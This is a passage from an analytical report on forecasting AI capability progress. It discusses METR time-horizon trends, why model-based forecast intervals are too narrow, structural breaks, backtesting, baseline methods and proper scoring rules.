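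Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the AI's tools. He says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. His projections come from linking one measure to another, and METR's January suite couldn't test them for the newest systems. However, if the usual ratio holds, a 50% horizon of one work week on the new suite would imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours, so the projection for OpenAI looks reasonable.

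The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those ranges gives a rough estimate of both horizons.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
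| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% estimates are extrapolated a long way from tasks of at least two hours, and they match Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because they don't include his adjustment. But the table helps explain why he finds such slow growth. The 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Forecasters can therefore find either rapid or slow progress in the same OpenAI data, depending on the success rate they choose.

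An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 10% of requests are impossible, a system has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by about a quarter. If 20% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero for any system.

Impossible requests can't plausibly explain the whole gap. A system with an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours on METR's scale should pass about 91% of tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's agents passed 46%, so impossible requests would have to make up about half of all requests to explain the difference.

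Differences in how the organisations measure human time could explain much more. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe such an expert, its 16-minute horizon could be as long as 160 minutes on METR's scale. At 160 minutes, the gap would be about 3.3x instead of 33x, which is about seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

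Together, the two explanations can reproduce OpenAI's October figures. If the human times for OpenAI's tasks are multiplied by ten, a system with a 50% horizon of 44 hours on METR's scale should pass about 59% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 45% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If 22% of all requests also fail regardless of the system's ability, those rates fall to 46% and 35%, matching OpenAI's figures. This match doesn't establish that the METR projection is correct, because tenfold is the top of the suggested range and the 22% was chosen to fit. The fit is also worse for short tasks. Excluding impossible requests, the same system should pass about 92% of 16-minute tasks, but Naam's adjusted figure is 80%.

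METR and OpenAI also measure different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring fell to 30% of the total, the average would drop to 41% without any change in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

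That effect could work in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents do well may give them more suitable tasks, which makes progress look faster. OpenAI's September edition instead reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which could make agents look worse as they improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble what researchers need done.

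The standards for success differ as well. In the September edition, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, estimated how long a human would have taken, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 20% of tasks had uncertain outcomes and all of them were failures, a reported success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 37%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, whereas the November edition describes tasks that agents complete on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI updated its method between the two editions, so joining their figures into one series could create a false break in the real-work data too.

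Google published figures for only one period, so they don't show whether its gap is growing. OpenAI's gap at 50% success grew fairly slowly between March and October, if METR's scale was doubling every 3.6 to 4 months. Its gap at 80% success grew much faster.

For distant milestones, whether the gap keeps growing matters more than its present size. If the gap is constant, the linking equation has a slope of 1 when real work replaces the new score. Even a 33x gap then delays every real-work milestone by the same five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Lifland's April 2025 forecast already allowed for such a gap by raising the horizon needed for a superhuman coder by a factor of 20, which covers most of Naam's gap on a logarithmic scale.

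A slope below 1 makes the delay grow with each doubling. Compared with a four-month doubling time on METR's scale, OpenAI's implied doubling times give a slope of 0.8 at 50% success and 0.2 at 80%. Five more doublings of the horizon on real work would take about two years at a slope of 0.8 and eight years at 0.2. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't show which slope will last.

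Some kinds of work give forecasters no trend to extrapolate. In its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A success rate of zero, like a perfect score, doesn't show how fast systems are improving. They could get much closer to a useful design while the rate stayed at zero.

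## Why are model-based forecasts overconfident?

Revised benchmarks and missing long tasks do more harm because forecasters' intervals are usually too narrow to allow for them. A forecaster is overconfident if their intervals miss the outcome too often. For example, 80% intervals should miss one outcome in five, so a forecaster whose 80% intervals miss half the time is badly overconfident.

A biased median is a different fault from an interval that is too narrow. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, which made her whole distribution too late. A wider interval would have covered the error but left the median too late. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the true spread is twice what the forecaster states, an 80% interval misses 52% of outcomes, half of them on each side. If the spread is right but the median is off by one standard deviation, the interval misses 40%, nearly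 all on the same side.

Forecasters in other fields have the same problem. Statistician Rob Hyndman's post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014) reports a test of exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method, on data that wasn't used to fit the model. Intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have had to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes.

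### Four sources of error

The gap between a forecast and the outcome has four parts:

outcome − forecast = noise + parameter error + wrong curve + later breaks

For time horizons, noise is the scatter of individual AI systems around the trend. Parameter error comes from estimating the trend's slope and level from limited data. The curve is wrong if, for example, the forecaster fits an exponential to something that is levelling off, or fits it to the wrong period. A structural break after the forecast is made changes the process, so even a forecast based on a perfect description of the past would miss it.

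R-bloggers' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren’t as good as we’d hope* uses a similar list and notes that standard prediction intervals typically include only the noise. The textbook formula for a straight-line fit also includes parameter error. It gives the variance of a forecast for time t as

s² × (1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of data points, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The 1 is for noise, and the other two terms are for parameter error. With 11 systems spread evenly from March 2023 to November 2025 and a milestone 1.8 years later, the three terms are 1, 0.09 and 1.2. Parameter error therefore contributes slightly more than noise. No term covers a wrong curve or a later break, because the formula assumes that the straight line is correct and will continue.

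METR's interval for the doubling time covers even less of the uncertainty. METR computes it by resampling task families, tasks and runs (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so it reflects how much the slope depends on METR's choice of tasks but not how much the systems scatter around the trend.

### The interval and the neighbouring estimates

Extending METR's January fits by the 4.97 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to a work month shows how much the interval leaves out.

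| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | Fit from 2024 | 440 days |
| 107 days | Lower end of the 95% interval for the fit from 2023 | 532 days |
| 130.8 days | Fit from 2023 | 650 days |
| 161 days | Upper end of the same interval | 800 days |
| 196.5 days | Fit from 2019 | 976 days |

The ends of the interval give dates 268 days apart. The three central estimates span 536 days, twice as much, and two of them fall outside the interval. METR calculated the interval correctly, but it describes how precisely the tasks determine the slope since 2023, not how uncertain the arrival date is.

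A forecaster who isn't sure which period to use can combine the fits:

total variance = average variance within the fits + variance between their central estimates

METR's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 68 days in the date. If all three fits have that much uncertainty and are weighted equally, the total standard deviation is 231 days, and the choice of period accounts for 91% of the variance. Someone convinced that progress sped up in 2024 might give the 2019 fit only 10% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two. The standard deviation would still be 177 days, 2.6 times what METR's interval implies.

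That calculation still assumes no further breaks. If the doubling time is 130.8 days for half of the doublings and then drops to 88.6, the milestone arrives 105 days early, almost at the lower end of METR's interval. If the doubling time instead rises to 196.5 days, the milestone arrives 163 days late, just beyond the upper end. A single change no larger than the differences between METR's own fits can therefore move the milestone roughly to either end of the interval.

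Some forecasters expect a break of this kind. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and can no longer expand so fast. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite. An interval fitted to data up to November 2025 doesn't account for either possibility.

### Why a break makes forecasts miss in the same direction

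The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied forecast failure, which occurs when a model predicts much worse than its fit to past data suggested it would. They concluded that the main cause is a shift in the average level of a series, and that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure by itself.

When a series varies around a constant mean, θ, a model that omits a relevant variable misses some of the variation, but its errors average zero and are about as large as its past errors. If the variables' effects change while the mean stays the same, the errors get larger but still average zero. But if the mean moves to θ*, forecasts are off by θ* − θ on average until the forecaster re-estimates the mean, even if the model described the past perfectly.

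Forecasts of UK output from 2008 to mid-2011 illustrate the problem. Models that closely fitted the previous fifty years made large errors in the recession, while cruder methods that adjusted to the latest data avoided systematic failure. The adjustments did not improve forecasts of unemployment, which the ordinary models already predicted well. It rose only from 5.5% to 8%, although output fell by 6%.

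Time horizons keep growing, so the relevant mean is their average growth rate. Suppose a forecaster still assumes a doubling time of 207 days after the true figure has fallen to 130.8 days. Every six-month forecast will then be too low by half a doubling, or about 30%. These misses all come from one shift, so ten of them are much weaker evidence that the forecaster is generally overconfident than ten unrelated misses would be.

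Clements and Hendry discuss a remedy called intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Extrapolating from the newest AI system instead of from the fitted line does the same thing. After an upward jump in level, forecasts from the old line stay too low, while forecasts from the newest system include the jump. However, the correction makes forecasts noisier because any error in the newest measurement carries over in full. For the next release, the correction doubles the variance due to noise, so the typical error grows by about 40%. It also doesn't correct for a changed slope, which requires a new estimate of recent growth.

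The reassuring result about wrong models doesn't extend to a model with the wrong trend. The error from omitting a variable can average out to zero, but the gap between an exponential and a curve that levels off keeps widening. Over five doublings, the wrong curve can produce forecast errors as large as those from a structural break.

### Few data points, and fewer independent ones

Forecasters can also underestimate parameter error by treating related data points as independent. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. At eight runs per task, that makes 112 results. But a system that passes a task once will usually pass it again. When m runs of each task have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of results is

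total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the 112 runs carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. METR allows for this by resampling whole families of tasks. Resampling only the runs would make the interval much too narrow.

Systems resemble each other too, because companies reuse data and training methods from one model to the next. If a system's distance from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with its predecessor's, the slope's standard error should be roughly 1.7 times the usual estimate. The 11 frontier systems in METR's January suite would then provide about as much information about the slope as four independent ones.

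A few related tasks can move a result by months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, that difference equals about three months of progress. Nearly all of the difference comes from five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is just especially good at optimisation problems.

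METR's intervals also treat the human times for tasks as exact. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from human attempts, and the rest rely on guesses. If those guesses tend to be too high or too low, the error would mostly affect results for the newest systems, the only ones that pass many of these tasks, so it would change the slope of the trend as well as its level. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives this as a reason METR might be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

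### Inputs that move together

A simulation model can cover every input's uncertainty and still produce an interval that is too narrow if it draws the inputs independently. The variance of a sum of two inputs is

Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 × Cov(a, b)

and independent draws set the last term to zero. When inputs are independent, high draws of one often coincide with low draws of another, which narrows the total. Real inputs may rise and fall together. Investors who are enthusiastic about AI pay for both more chips and more researchers, and in a slump they cut both.

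In the earlier worked example, effective compute has to grow ten-million-fold. Suppose real compute grows 3.6x a year, with an 80% range of 2.3x to 5.6x, and algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by another 3.0x a year, with a range of 1.9x to 4.7x. If the two are independent, the 80% interval for the wait is 5.4 to 9.2 years. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 4.9 to 10.8 years, which is about 50% wider even though the range for each input is the same.

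The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a model adds up seven equally uncertain delays, a correlation of 0.5 between them doubles the spread of the total. Correlation can also be negative. If a shortage of chips makes companies work harder on efficient algorithms, faster algorithmic progress partly offsets the slower growth in chips, and drawing the two inputs independently makes the interval too wide.

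Inputs estimated from the same data can also share an error. If METR overestimates the newest system's horizon, the starting point is too high and the fitted doubling time is too short, and both make the forecast too early. A simulation that draws the starting horizon and the doubling time independently allows their errors to cancel, even though errors from the same mismeasurement would add up.

### Agreement between methods

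Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the methods aren't fully independent. Sarma and colleagues write that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. But experts and market traders can see the models' forecasts and METR's chart before giving their own forecasts, and the AI 2027 simulation took its doubling time from METR's data.

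Averaging k equally uncertain estimates with a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard deviation by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If three methods are equally precise and their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation 0.58 times that of a single method. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 0.93, and adding more such methods can never bring it below 0.89. An average of three methods that mostly use METR's data is therefore little more precise than one of them.

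Corporate investment is flawed evidence for a similar reason. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest claims about when it will arrive. Their spending and their forecasts may reflect the same belief.

### Choosing the curve after seeing the data

Forecasters also compute fitted intervals as if they had chosen the curve and the period in advance. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019, so the choice of period hardly seemed to matter. By January 2026, METR estimated that growth since 2023 was 50% faster than growth over the full series.

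A forecaster who looks at several fits and reports the most striking one biases the forecast. Suppose the pace never changed, and three independent estimates of the doubling time each have METR's margin of error. The shortest will on average be 12 days too short, which moves the work-month forecast about two months earlier. METR's periods overlap, so the bias would be smaller, but an interval calculated only for the chosen fit doesn't account for it. Choosing the slowest fit biases the forecast in the opposite direction.

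The choice of curve matters more for distant dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves for ability over time to METR's results: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probabilities, are all 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others reach any horizon eventually. The main analysis used only results from METR's January 2026 suite. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that older results go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and expected some of the curves to fit that earlier trend badly, but with the older results added, the four still fitted about equally well.

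The same analysis compares two definitions of an 80% horizon. One applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and the other to a task picked at random, which may be unusually hard. The two horizons differ by about a factor of ten. In an example with accelerating curves and a very distant threshold, switching definitions moves the expected date by only about 0.9 years, because both horizons grow at the same pace. Replacing the accelerating curve with a straight line moves it by about 1.7 years.

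### When readers drop the condition

A forecast can be well calibrated for the question the forecaster answered and overconfident for the one its readers have in mind. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nothing slows progress. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and the milestone has only a 10% chance of arriving by then in that case, the overall probability is

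0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

In that case, a newspaper that reports the end of 2028 as the median date overstates by 12 percentage points the probability that the milestone is reached by then, even if the model is exactly right.

Extending a trend at a fixed doubling time can also understate the chance of faster progress, because it assumes that AI won't speed up research any more than it already does. Suppose this method gives a milestone a 50% probability, but there is a 25% chance that AI will speed up research further, which would raise the probability to 90%. The overall probability is then 60%. A forecast can also affect the conditions it assumes. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of early dates attract funding and talent, which may speed up development.

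Readers also tend to forget that a forecast applies only to a certain kind of task. METR says that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An interval for when AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks is therefore too narrow if it is used to forecast when AI can do an employee's work for a month.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts, because governments need to know how a date would change under different policies. But to get an overall probability, forecasters still have to estimate how likely each condition is, and a trend in benchmark scores contains almost no information about that.

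### Intervals that are too wide

Forecasters can avoid overconfidence by making every interval very wide, but an 80% interval that contains the outcome 99% of the time is also badly calibrated, and it does little to help people choose between plans.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's intervals because those for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously more capable. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure one system or spot a change over a few months. But overlapping intervals don't show that METR can't rank two systems, because both faced the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens both time horizons and has less effect on their ratio. If each horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard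 deviation of the difference is about 0.3 doublings, compared with 0.7 if the errors were independent. METR says that the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", so the real correlation is probably lower than 0.8.

Even a very wide interval can be informative if it is lopsided. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a median around mid-2032. He therefore put 40% of the probability in the first five years of the range and another 40% in the remaining 53, or about 8% a year before the median and less than 1% a year after it. Someone planning for the next decade could use that distribution, but wouldn't learn much from the endpoints alone.

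Better data are the best reason to narrow an interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Leaving out a source of error also narrows an interval, but without making the forecast more accurate.

### Are explicit models still better than judgement?

Overly narrow model intervals are not a reason to prefer unaided judgement. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Recent panels have also underestimated the pace of progress on several measures. A person who names a range of dates may omit the same sources of error as a model, and nobody else can check which ones.

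Better evidence supports keeping models simple. METR compared more than ten ways of calculating time horizons by testing how well each predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The best was simpler than METR's own method because it used one slope for all systems instead of one for each. In economics, crude forecasting rules have often beaten elaborate models, and Clements and Hendry argue that this is because the elaborate models fail to adjust after a shift.

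These results compare models with other models, so they don't prove that a model beats a thoughtful person.

Making a model explicit lets critics correct its interval. In one case, accounting for the choice of period raised the standard deviation from 68 days to 231. But readers may trust a published interval more than they would trust a hunch, which was titotal's main objection to AI 2027.

Forecasters still need judgement to account for later breaks, because data from before a break can't show when it will come or how large it will be. They can put that judgement into the model as explicit numbers. For example, a forecaster might assume a one in three chance that the doubling time changes to 88.6 or 196.5 days halfway to the milestone. This is a guess, but other people can dispute it and calculate how much a different guess would move the forecast date.

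## How can forecasts of AI progress be tested and calibrated?

Forecasters can use a backtest to check whether adding an explicit guess about structural breaks to a model improves its forecasts. They fit the model only to data available at a past date, then score its predictions against what happened later. This is faster than waiting for the big milestones, which would take years.

### Replaying old forecasts

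A backtest has five steps:

1. Choose a past date and collect the data exactly as they stood on that date.
2. Fit the model, using only those data to choose the curve and the fitting period.
3. Predict the results at fixed distances ahead, such as six months.
4. Score the predictions against what happened.
5. Move the date forward and repeat until the data run out.

An expanding window, like the one Epoch AI used to compare its eight curves, keeps all the old data at each step, while a rolling window drops the oldest.

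The first step is easy to get wrong because organisations revise old results. Suppose someone replays a December 2025 forecast of when AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one work month (167 hours). On METR's original task suite, the only one available then, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Extrapolating from those figures gives March 2028. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and revised the horizon to 320 minutes and the doubling time to 131 days, which gives September 2027. If AI reaches the milestone in late 2027, a replay with the revised figures will look very accurate, although nobody could have used those figures in December 2025.

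The ECI can also leak future information into tests of past forecasts, because it estimates all systems and benchmarks together. A benchmark published in 2026 can change the score of a system from 2024. The replay from autumn 2024 by Ho and colleagues had this weakness. Costa records releases, results, corrections and revisions as separate dated events, and this kind of record would prevent the leak.

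*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 language models. Two predict a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score. This measure is either the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, or the first principal component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models.

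They split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and expanded the training window one group at a time. At each step, they recalculated the principal component from the data available by then, excluding the benchmark to be predicted. Elo ratings are harder to restrict to an earlier date because a rating is meaningful only within the pool of models used to calculate it.

The table gives typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points.

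| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

A middle step helped in three cases and did a lot of harm in the fourth. The test includes few frontier models, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In February 2025 the researchers predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-bug benchmark, by January 2026. They used the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because it needs only public data. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. The miss was smaller than the typical error in the backtest and equals about three months of progress on their curve. The forecast was too high, although they had warned that it might be too low because it ignored gains from models that reason for longer.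 Some of their test windows covered only two months, so the backtest provided little evidence about errors a year ahead.

### A baseline to beat

A typical error of 9.5 points is hard to judge without a baseline, meaning a forecast so simple that anyone could make it. For a series that grows steadily, a good baseline is a random walk with drift, which takes the latest value and adds the average past growth:

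forecast τ years ahead = latest value + τ × (latest value − value m years earlier) / m

The values are logarithms, and only the first and last points in the fitting period matter.

For time horizons, a two-point baseline could run from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025). That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The baseline then predicts 7.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later. METR's fits to data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 predicted 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours, and METR measured 12. The 2019 fit was less accurate than the two-point baseline, and the 2023 fit was only slightly more accurate.

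In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this baseline on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They estimated each technology's growth rate from the latest five yearly changes in cost, predicted costs up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward one year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these forecasts overlap, they compared the results with those from simulated cost histories put through the same procedure.

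If yearly surprises are independent, the expected squared error after τ years is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of one squared yearly surprise. The first τ comes from new surprises, which pile up over time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the growth rate, an error that repeats every year. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the surprises from the same few data points. Taking square roots gives the typical error, measured in yearly surprises:

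| Years ahead | Growth rate from 5 yearly changes | Growth rate from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The real errors grew with forecast distance about as the formula predicts, but they were typically about 40% larger, probably because surprises come in runs, with one unusually good year often following another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and got a close match at almost every distance, but they had chosen its value to match those same errors. A separate estimate from the individual cost series was much lower and fitted less well.

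Longer fitting periods gave smaller errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest period that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. These errors include the effects of obvious breaks in some of the series. So for technology in general, a forecaster needs a specific reason to discard old data. For AI, the evidence of a speed-up in 2024 may be such a reason.

Farmer and Lafond's test used information that forecasters at the time wouldn't have had. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. AI forecasters do something similar when they pick a measure because it has risen smoothly so far.

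In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly surprises. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's time horizons grow about sevenfold a year. If the fitted relationship held at that speed, a typical yearly surprise would multiply or divide the horizon by about four. This is a long extrapolation, because the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, got cheaper by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

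### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters need a scoring rule that they can't beat by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believed 60% would then do best, on average, by stating 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as one whose expected penalty is lowest when forecasters state what they believe. Three are in common use, and lower is better for each:

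Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −log(probability given to what happened)

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

In the Brier score, p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The log score depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the forecaster gave 50% to what happened, 3.2 for 4%, and infinite for zero. A simulation in which no draw comes near the outcome can get an infinite penalty, so modellers should reserve a little probability for results outside the simulated range.

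The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades forecasts of quantities such as dates. For each date x, it takes F(x), the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by x, subtracts 1 if the milestone has arrived by then or 0 if not, and squares the difference. This gives a Brier score for each date, and CRPS adds these up over all possible dates. The result is in years, and for a forecast of a single date it equals the number of years between that date and the milestone's arrival. CRPS can also partly grade forecasts of milestones that are still ahead, because we already know whether the milestone had arrived by each past date.

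The next table scores two forecasts of a time horizon with the same median and bell-shaped uncertainty, measured in doublings.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Score | Outcome at the median | Outcome one doubling away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | CRPS | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| One doubling | CRPS | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Half a doubling | Log score | 0.23 | 2.23 |
| One doubling | Log score | 0.92 | 1.42 |

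Both rules reward the narrow forecast when it is right and penalise it when it misses. The log score penalises the miss more heavily.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a set 4%, another gives every event 20%, and 11% of them happen. The first forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.103 against 0.106, where lower is better), but the second has the better average log score (0.38 against 0.39, where lower is again better). Contest organisers should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

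*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, partly because the CRPS favours outcomes near the median even if the forecast made them unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2041. The CRPS is 3.5 years whether it arrives in 2027 or in 2034, which the forecaster had ruled out. The log score for 2034 would be infinite. Measuring time horizons in doublings instead of minutes can also change which forecast has the better CRPS, but not which has the better log score.

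### What a handful of results can show

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to a research speed-up that the project concluded had happened by November. A miss like this should shift confidence towards forecasters who gave the event a higher probability. If one forecaster gives an event a 4% chance, another gives it 20%, and the event happens, the odds in favour of the second forecaster rise by a factor of 5 (20/4). Someone who considered the two equally credible beforehand should now give the second an 83% chance of having the better model.

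That calculation is only fair if nobody picked the event because it was a miss. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent calls at 4%, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

Events that don't happen are also evidence. Each one favours the 4% forecaster over the 20% forecaster by 0.96/0.80, or 1.2 to 1, and 19 of them together favour the 4% forecaster by 32 to 1. If one event then happens, the record still favours the 4% forecaster by about 6 to 1. How much the November miss counts against the model therefore depends on how many comparable predictions it made. Those predictions also share assumptions about growth, so their misses would tend to occur together.

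Interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, is a direct check on overconfidence. On average, eight out of ten 80% intervals should contain the outcome. If only six do, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster with independent intervals would get six or fewer 12% of the time. The same 60% hit rate would be stronger evidence over more intervals, since a calibrated forecaster would score 60% or lower only 3% of the time with 20 intervals and 1% of the time with 30.

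Poorly calibrated forecasters can also pass when the sample is small. If a grader checks ten 80% intervals and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a well-calibrated forecaster, the grader would reject a forecaster only when five or fewer intervals contain the outcome. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes would pass 63% of the time. Long-range AI forecasts can be tested even fewer times. METR's series starts in 2019, so it allows about three non-overlapping two-year tests.

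Date intervals are also hard to score because they resolve at different times. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for AI agents matching human experts on RE-Bench, an AI research benchmark, runs from August 2025 to May 2033. If agents reached that level in 2027, the forecast would immediately count as a hit, but nobody could record a late miss until the interval ended in 2033. Coverage calculated only from milestones that have arrived therefore leaves out forecasts that predicted too early a date and are still waiting for the milestone.

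Coverage alone is also easy to game. A forecaster could get almost exactly 80% coverage by giving extremely wide intervals eight times out of ten and extremely narrow ones twice. A fuller check finds the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the percentiles cluster at both ends, the forecasts are too narrow, and if they cluster at one end, the forecasts are biased. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied this check to forecasts from the random-walk baseline and from Wright's law, which relates cost to total production. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

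### Allowing for breaks, and what it costs

The simplest remedy after a break is to fit the model to a shorter period. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. The average of all 500 is about halfway between the old level and the new one, while the average of the last 250 doesn't have this bias. For the ECI, averaging equal periods before and after the 2024 break would give a pace of 11.9 points a year, when the new pace was 15.5.

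Old data can still be worth keeping. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that the full record is best when nothing has changed, and examines when older observations help after a break. For a simple average, using all the data beats using only the new data if

size of break < σ × √(1/d + 1/k)

where σ is the typical scatter of one observation, d is the number of observations since the break and k is the number before it. Suppose yearly ECI gains scatter by 4 points and there are two years of data on each side. The right-hand side is then 4 points. A break of 7.2 points a year, like the one in 2024, justifies dropping the old data, but a break of 3 points doesn't.

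Forecasters can also keep old data but give them less weight. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), the best weights after a sudden break are constant within each period but differ between periods. It also reports that no method of choosing periods or weights seems fully satisfactory. It suggests, among other options, averaging several forecasts that reduce the weight on older data at rates from 1% to 4% per observation. With only a dozen AI systems, the oldest would still count at least 64% as much as the newest, so the result would be close to a fit that weights all systems equally.

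Every method of allowing for breaks has a price if no break has happened.

| Method | Protects against | Cost if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a line to the newer half of the data | A past change in slope | Typical error in the slope is 2.8 times as large |
| Start from the newest system instead of the fitted line | A past jump in level | Typical error for the next release is about 40% larger |
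| Start halfway between the two | Half of a past jump | Typical error for the next release is about 12% larger |
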